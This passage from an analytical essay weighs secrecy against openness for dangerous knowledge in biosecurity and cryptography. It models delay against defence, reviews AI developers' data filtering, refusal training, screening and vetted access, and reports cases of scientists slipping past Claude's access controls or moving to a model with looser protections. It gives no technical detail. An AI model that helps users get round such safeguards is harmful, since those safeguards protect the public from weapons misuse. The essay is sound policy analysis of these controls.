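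The *Progressive* ruling and the withheld reading list support another argument for restraint, which is that an assembled account can be hazardous even if every part is public. Even when all the data are on the internet, a beginner may not be able to select the right parts. In Active Site's trial, many beginners had eight weeks and full internet access but never found the roughly 14 bits of information they needed to choose the right pieces of DNA.

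### The case against secrecy

The most obvious drawback of secrecy is that defenders lose the information too. Lewis and colleagues describe a 2013 case in which researchers reported a new type of a known toxin and said that existing antitoxins did not work against it. The researchers withheld its genetic sequence until someone had developed a treatment, but this limited how many laboratories could work on one. When other laboratories later received samples, they found that an existing antitoxin neutralised the toxin.

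Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to correct. In this episode, the alarming claim lasted longer because few people could check it. In the *Progressive* case, the magazine asked Warren to lift the injunction, and the government classified his reply, so the defendants could not read why he had ruled against them. Bostrom quotes the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz's argument that people with access to secrets gain status from them, and so have a personal interest in seeing publication as a threat.

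Similar complaints come from within effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and funds much work on catastrophic pandemics. In a post on its forum, Crawford, Adamson and Ladish argue that people shut down useful conversations by calling something an information hazard, sometimes even when it is already public. Nobody can challenge the objection, because explaining it might be hazardous too. They fear that the discussion will move to places with no rules, and that talented newcomers will conclude that nobody is working on the problem. Other critics in the movement say that junior researchers defer to senior ones without hearing their reasons, and that outsiders distrust policy proposals whose justification they aren't allowed to see.

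Gregory Lewis, the lead author of the biotechnology paper, disagreed in a comment on the post. He wrote that information hazards are often not the main reason for discretion. He argued that biosecurity is an old field with powerful interests, and that an inexperienced person who promotes a good idea clumsily can discredit it. One of the post's authors accepted much of this, but replied that people had cut short several conversations about disease even when the author was being careful. Lewis's explanation is plausible, but it partly supports the critics, because if the real concern is reputation, people can discuss it openly, and calling it an information hazard prevents that.

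The al-Qaeda email suggests that public alarm can give people ideas, which is a reason to say less. But trying to suppress information also draws attention to it, often more than a warning would. Lewis and colleagues think that trying to make information secret at a late stage can be counterproductive, because a public argument over publication lets everyone see which results the experts fear most.

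### Weighing delay against defence

A simple model shows how these arguments fit together. Suppose secrecy delays the spread of a finding by T years, and that the finding would add a risk r in each of those years if it were public. For small risks, secrecy then prevents a total risk of about r × T. Let D be the risk that defenders would have removed over the same period if they had known about the finding. The result is

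net benefit of secrecy = rT − D

Here are two hypothetical findings. Finding A is a way to make a disease more dangerous. Others are unlikely to rediscover it soon, and defenders could do little about it. Finding B is evidence that a vaccine doesn't work against a virus already circulating in animals. Someone else will notice this within a year, but vaccine makers who learned of it now could use that time to start on a better vaccine.

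| | Finding A | Finding B |
|---|---|---|
| Delay from secrecy, T | 10 years | 1 year |
| Added risk of a catastrophe per year, r | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Risk that secrecy prevents, rT | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| Protection that defenders lose, D | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Net benefit of secrecy | +0.8 points | −0.2 points |

The two findings are equally dangerous if misused, but secrecy helps with A and does harm with B, mainly because the virus in B could cause an outbreak without anyone's help. Lewis and colleagues make this point about the bird flu papers by treating nature as one of the "bad actors". Publishing the details might help a terrorist, but withholding them makes it harder to watch for dangerous changes in wild viruses.

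If defenders lose the same amount of protection d every year, then D = dT, and the net benefit of the delay is (r − d) × T. A longer delay therefore makes the benefit or harm larger but can't turn one into the other. The sign depends on whether attackers or defenders would make better use of the information.

Secrecy also does harm that doesn't depend on how long it lasts, for example because a ban attracts attention. Suppose this harm amounts to 0.2 percentage points for finding A. Before subtracting that harm, secrecy has a net benefit of 0.08 points a year (0.1 − 0.02), so it has to last at least two and a half years to be worthwhile. A delay of eight months, as in the *Progressive* case, would do more harm than good.

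Coordinated disclosure reduces the harm of secrecy by telling defenders first. If the discoverer of B told only the vaccine makers, and this cut the defenders' loss from 0.3% to 0.05%, secrecy towards everyone else would have a net benefit of 0.05 points. That requires a trusted way to decide who gets the details, which the advisory board lacked in 2012. *A national framework for managing dual-use research of concern* recommends building one, with different levels of access for different data and a record of who has used the data. It also recommends that publishers, funders and security agencies agree on criteria for delaying or removing details of a method.

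The numbers in the model are much easier to make up than to measure. Nobody can observe r for a weapon that nobody has built, and the people best placed to estimate it may have an interest in publishing or in secrecy. Lewis and colleagues recommend caution when the hazard is uncertain, because underestimating a catastrophe does more harm than overestimating it. Their advice is reasonable for finding A, but for finding B the defenders' loss is just as uncertain and could also be catastrophic.

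T is uncertain too. AI may shorten it, especially for flaws in software and ciphers, which a capable model can find without laboratory experiments.

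## What do developers and governments withhold today?

AI developers now make some of the decisions about secrecy that once fell mostly to editors and governments. They can keep dangerous knowledge out of a model, or leave it in and limit who may use it. They publish much more about these limits on use than about the knowledge they leave out.

### Who filters training data

OpenAI made one of the clearest public statements about filtering for a released model when it published its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025. It said it had filtered harmful content from the pretraining data, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge, using filters built for the earlier GPT-4o. It didn't say how much text the filters removed or how often they were wrong. OpenAI also trained gpt-oss further on biology to estimate how dangerous a misuser could make it, and found the result less capable than its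 closed model o3. But it published no comparison with an unfiltered copy, so outsiders can't tell how much the filters contributed.

Other developers have disclosed less about their products. Google listed "safety filtering" among the steps in preparing data for Gemini 2.5, without saying whether this covered weapons. Anthropic published the filtering study by Chen and colleagues, but that study was an experiment and doesn't describe how Anthropic trains Claude. The technical reports for two Chinese open-weight models, DeepSeek-V3 (2024) and Kimi K2 (2025), describe selecting text for quality and mention no filter for weapons-related material, though the developers may have used one without reporting it.

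These documents all predate the models of 2026, and it is unclear how far the practice has spread since. The European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI lists data filtering as an example of a safeguard but lets developers choose whether to use it.

Developers have a good reason to keep some details private, since a list of removed documents would show an attacker what to read. But publishing the share of text removed, the filter's error rate or the model's score on a proxy test would help an attacker very little, and without these figures nobody outside the company can tell a careful filter from a token one.

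### Leaving the knowledge in

The other common measures control how people use knowledge that the model still has:

| Measure | Does the model have the knowledge? | Does it protect a model whose weights are public? |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering training data | No, if the filter works | Yes, until someone teaches the model the subject |
| Training the model to refuse | Yes | Very little |
| Screening conversations | Yes | No |
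| Giving vetted users wider access | Yes | No |

Screening can produce mostly false alarms when harmful requests are rare. In a hypothetical example, 100 of 10 million biology conversations are harmful, and a classifier catches 99% of those and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. It would flag 99 harmful conversations and about 10,000 harmless ones, so only about 1% of its alarms would be real. A developer might therefore want to know who is asking as well as what they ask. NTI reports from interviews that safeguards often hinder legitimate biologists.

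Vetted access is meant to solve this problem. In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to approved cybersecurity partners, in a programme called Project Glasswing. A week later, OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind, a model for biology and drug discovery, through a similar programme whose first partners included the drug companies Amgen and Moderna. According to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), OpenAI said in September that its Astra model had reached a "critical" threshold in cybersecurity and that only trusted testers would at first have access to its strongest cyber abilities.

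A programme that limits access to vetted users works only as well as its identity checks. NTI cites reports that unauthorised people were using Mythos Preview within days of the announcement.

### Scientists who already have the expertise

The trials with beginners provide little evidence about people who already work in a laboratory. Information about that group is rare, but Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for research that could have supported the development of biological weapons. The report covers activity that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026.

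Two of the cases involved gain-of-function research, which gives a pathogen new or stronger abilities. Another involved altering viruses to evade immune defences. The other two involved toxins, and one of these was presented as a search for new medicines. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* notes that Anthropic did not name the researchers or their institutions, so outsiders can't check Anthropic's interpretation of the cases.

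Anthropic took the cases as evidence that state actors of concern are linked to significant dual-use research and often get past its access controls. In a passage that Bettelheim and Owens quote, it wrote that the cases were not evidence "of the imminence of biological threats". In a separate 30-day check on institutions it considers adversarial, it found about 35 biological research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

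The biodefence scholar Gregory Koblentz was even more cautious. He told Gounder (2026, *Anthropic report*) that all the pathogens in question already cause disease in parts of the world, so studying them isn't suspicious in itself. A military institute may be trying to protect its own troops. Researchers who hide their identity may be concealing a weapons programme, or may just want the best tool for their careers. Koblentz would need to know about their funding, their publications and their country's activities before drawing a conclusion.

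The five cases are therefore weak evidence of weapons programmes, but good evidence that some of the users who worry developers are trained scientists. In two of the cases, the researchers wanted help with a funding application. A data filter aimed at beginners would do little to hinder such scientists, because they can find and understand the literature themselves. A model can save them time and perhaps supply the few bits of information they still lack.

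That makes identity checks more useful for this group than keeping knowledge out of the model. Anthropic reached a similar conclusion, writing that it needs information about accounts and institutions to verify users. But its checks cover only its own models, and one group that Claude had refused turned to another AI model with looser protections. Gounder reports that Anthropic has not named that model or disclosed how it responded, and that no US law required the company to screen for such requests or publish anything about them.

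### The weaknesses that nobody has published

In cryptography, developers are withholding discoveries as well as access to models. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that each company had discovered flaws in cryptographic methods that internet security relies on, while its researchers were testing unreleased models. Because the flaws lie in the mathematics of these methods, fixing one program won't remove them. The companies said the findings pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the new US standards for quantum-resistant cryptography.

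Both companies had already told the US government. Three days earlier, the US National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes, and two other agencies had confirmed in a statement that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use. The agencies did not consider these discoveries "an immediate and widespread threat", and did not identify the cryptographic methods affected.

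*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) describes private discussions between AI developers and the government that began in the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the government that they were making much faster progress than expected on mathematics that could help to break encryption. They had not broken it, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause. One fear among intelligence officials was that China could steal the work and finish it.

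VandeHei writes that it is unclear whether every company paused, but two anonymous sources told Reuters that all three did (*US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work*, carried by Geo News, 2026). They said that Google's research had almost stopped in November, and one of them said that Anthropic's had been on hold since October. In their joint statement, the companies don't mention a pause, but they say they have restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models, and kept their methods and the exact dates of discovery secret. They also say they are adding safeguards so that their commercial and internal models don't help anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

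Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for her work on the foundations of cryptography, welcomes coordination between the laboratories and security agencies (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, 2026). She accepts that discoverers may need to hold back details while others prepare a repair, but she opposes slowing the research itself. People trust a cipher because experts have spent years failing to break it, so less research means less reason for trust. She also argues that nobody can confine mathematics to one country or a few laboratories, and that a pause would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries.

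Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in the subject, but her argument is persuasive on its merits. HAWK's designers were able to withdraw their scheme before anyone relied on it only because somebody had looked for the flaw. Her argument is less convincing about theft, because a spy can steal a discovery only once someone has made it, even if the company that made it keeps it locked away. Whether a pause helps depends on whether rivals are more likely to steal the result or to find it themselves.

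The companies don't entirely agree with her or with the government. Their joint statement cites Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries. A day later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a podcast that the government was right to decide how this work proceeds and "who sees what when".

The NSA is considering further restrictions, according to Reuters' sources. These include security clearances for people in the AI industry who do sensitive work on cryptography, limits on what commercial users can do, and a first look at any significant finding for the agency. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements. If they were, they would be the strictest American limits on cryptography since the 1990s, when the government tried and failed to control the export of strong encryption. One source said that some foreign cryptographers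 could lose access to their own work. In the *Progressive* case, the defendants similarly could not read the judge's reasons.

Secrecy already harms defenders. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, the security researcher Christopher Soghoian (2026) complains that NIST, the US standards agency, has issued only one statement, which names no algorithms, and that the experts who know the details have promised not to discuss them. The public has to rely on hints that may be wrong. The announcement also revealed to every other laboratory that such weaknesses exist and that AI can find them.

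Reuters' report mentions estimates that Chinese models are only 90 days behind American ones. If a rival needed only an equally good model, it could find the same weaknesses about 90 days after they were first discovered. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish replacing the affected cryptography in their own systems in the first half of 2027, with critical systems first, and many organisations will be slower. On those assumptions, a rival would probably find the weaknesses before defenders had finished. But a rival may also need a great deal of computing power and the right experts, and the 90-day estimate is rough.

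A pause could shorten the time further. One source complained that it had already set Anthropic back nearly two months. If competitors kept working, 60 lost days would use up two thirds of a 90-day lead in this field. Soghoian told Reuters that "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math", which is probably right in the long run, but defenders need secrecy only until they have replaced the old methods.

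### One leak among ten developers

When several developers know how to build a model with a dangerous ability, withholding that ability works only if they all do so. If ten developers each have an independent 10% chance of letting the knowledge through, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%.

One developer can't change this much by being careful:

| Chance of a leak at each developer | Chance of at least one leak |
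|---|---|
| 10% at all ten | 65% |
| 10% at nine, zero at the tenth | 61% |
| 1% at nine, 50% at the tenth | 54% |
| 1% at all ten | 10% |

A perfect filter at one company lowers the total by only four points. In the third row, nine companies are ten times as careful as in the first row, but one careless competitor undoes most of the benefit.

The leaks are unlikely to be independent, though. Developers train on much of the same public text and may use similar classifiers, so a document that gets past one filter may get past several. Suppose there is a 5% chance that some shared mistake defeats all ten filters, and that each developer's own mistakes bring its total chance of a leak to 10%. The chance of at least one leak is then about 45%. If every leak had the same cause, it would be 10%. Competition could instead make a leak more likely, because when most companies withhold a capability,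 the others can win customers by offering it. With a 10% chance at each developer, the true figure could be anywhere from 10% to 100%, so the 65% is only an illustration.

A single leak does more damage when the knowledge is compact. If a model on a company's server reveals a short fact, the user can write it down and keep it even after the company closes the account. The user can also pass it to other people, or paste it into a model whose training data was filtered to exclude it, which makes the filtering largely irrelevant for that fact. With a broad skill such as finding software flaws, the user has to go back to the model for each new task, so the company can end the help by closing the account.

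This difference disappears when the leak is an open-weight model, since anyone with a copy keeps the skill as well as the facts. In 2025, the University of Oxford's *Study finds filtered data stops openly-available AI models from performing dangerous tasks* cited a reported lag of 6 to 12 months between the best closed models and open-weight ones. The 2026 Singapore Consensus puts the lag at several months. The 90-day estimate compares Chinese models with American ones, so it doesn't measure this gap. If a closed developer limits an ability to vetted users, the public may have a similar ability within a year, unless open-weight developers withhold it too.

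### Controls that do not depend on ignorance

Some safeguards still work when an attacker already has the dangerous knowledge. In DNA order screening, for example, companies that make DNA compare each order with known dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. Screening is voluntary in the United States, so a buyer needs only one supplier that doesn't check, which is the same weakness the ten developers have.

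A bill that Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced in February 2026 would make both checks compulsory. NTI calls it the first serious bipartisan attempt to do so, though in the spring it was unclear whether Congress would pass it. Analysts warn that comparing orders with known sequences may not be enough once AI can design unfamiliar ones. Current proposals recommend predicting what a sequence would do, which is much harder.

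Chemical controls are older and more formal. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, requires its 193 member states to declare certain activities involving listed chemicals and accept international inspections. Domestic rules have more gaps. The main US programme for protecting dangerous chemicals from theft lapsed in July 2023, when Congress failed to renew it, and had not been restored two years later. These controls apply whether or not a model can describe a molecule, but they are weaker for ingredients with many ordinary uses.

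In cybersecurity, the equivalent is to remove the flaw. In August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies warned that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). Patching ordinary software is largely up to its owners, but the government has begun to press for changes in cryptography. In June, President Trump signed an order to speed up the move to methods that resist quantum computers. In December, the NSA told the operators of classified and military networks to accelerate that move immediately. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report that the NSA's guidance also instructs operators to find and remove several unapproved encryption methods, including some that websites commonly use.

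Once everyone has replaced a weak encryption method, the secret of how to break it loses most of its value. It keeps some value because new encryption can't protect old messages that an attacker has already copied.
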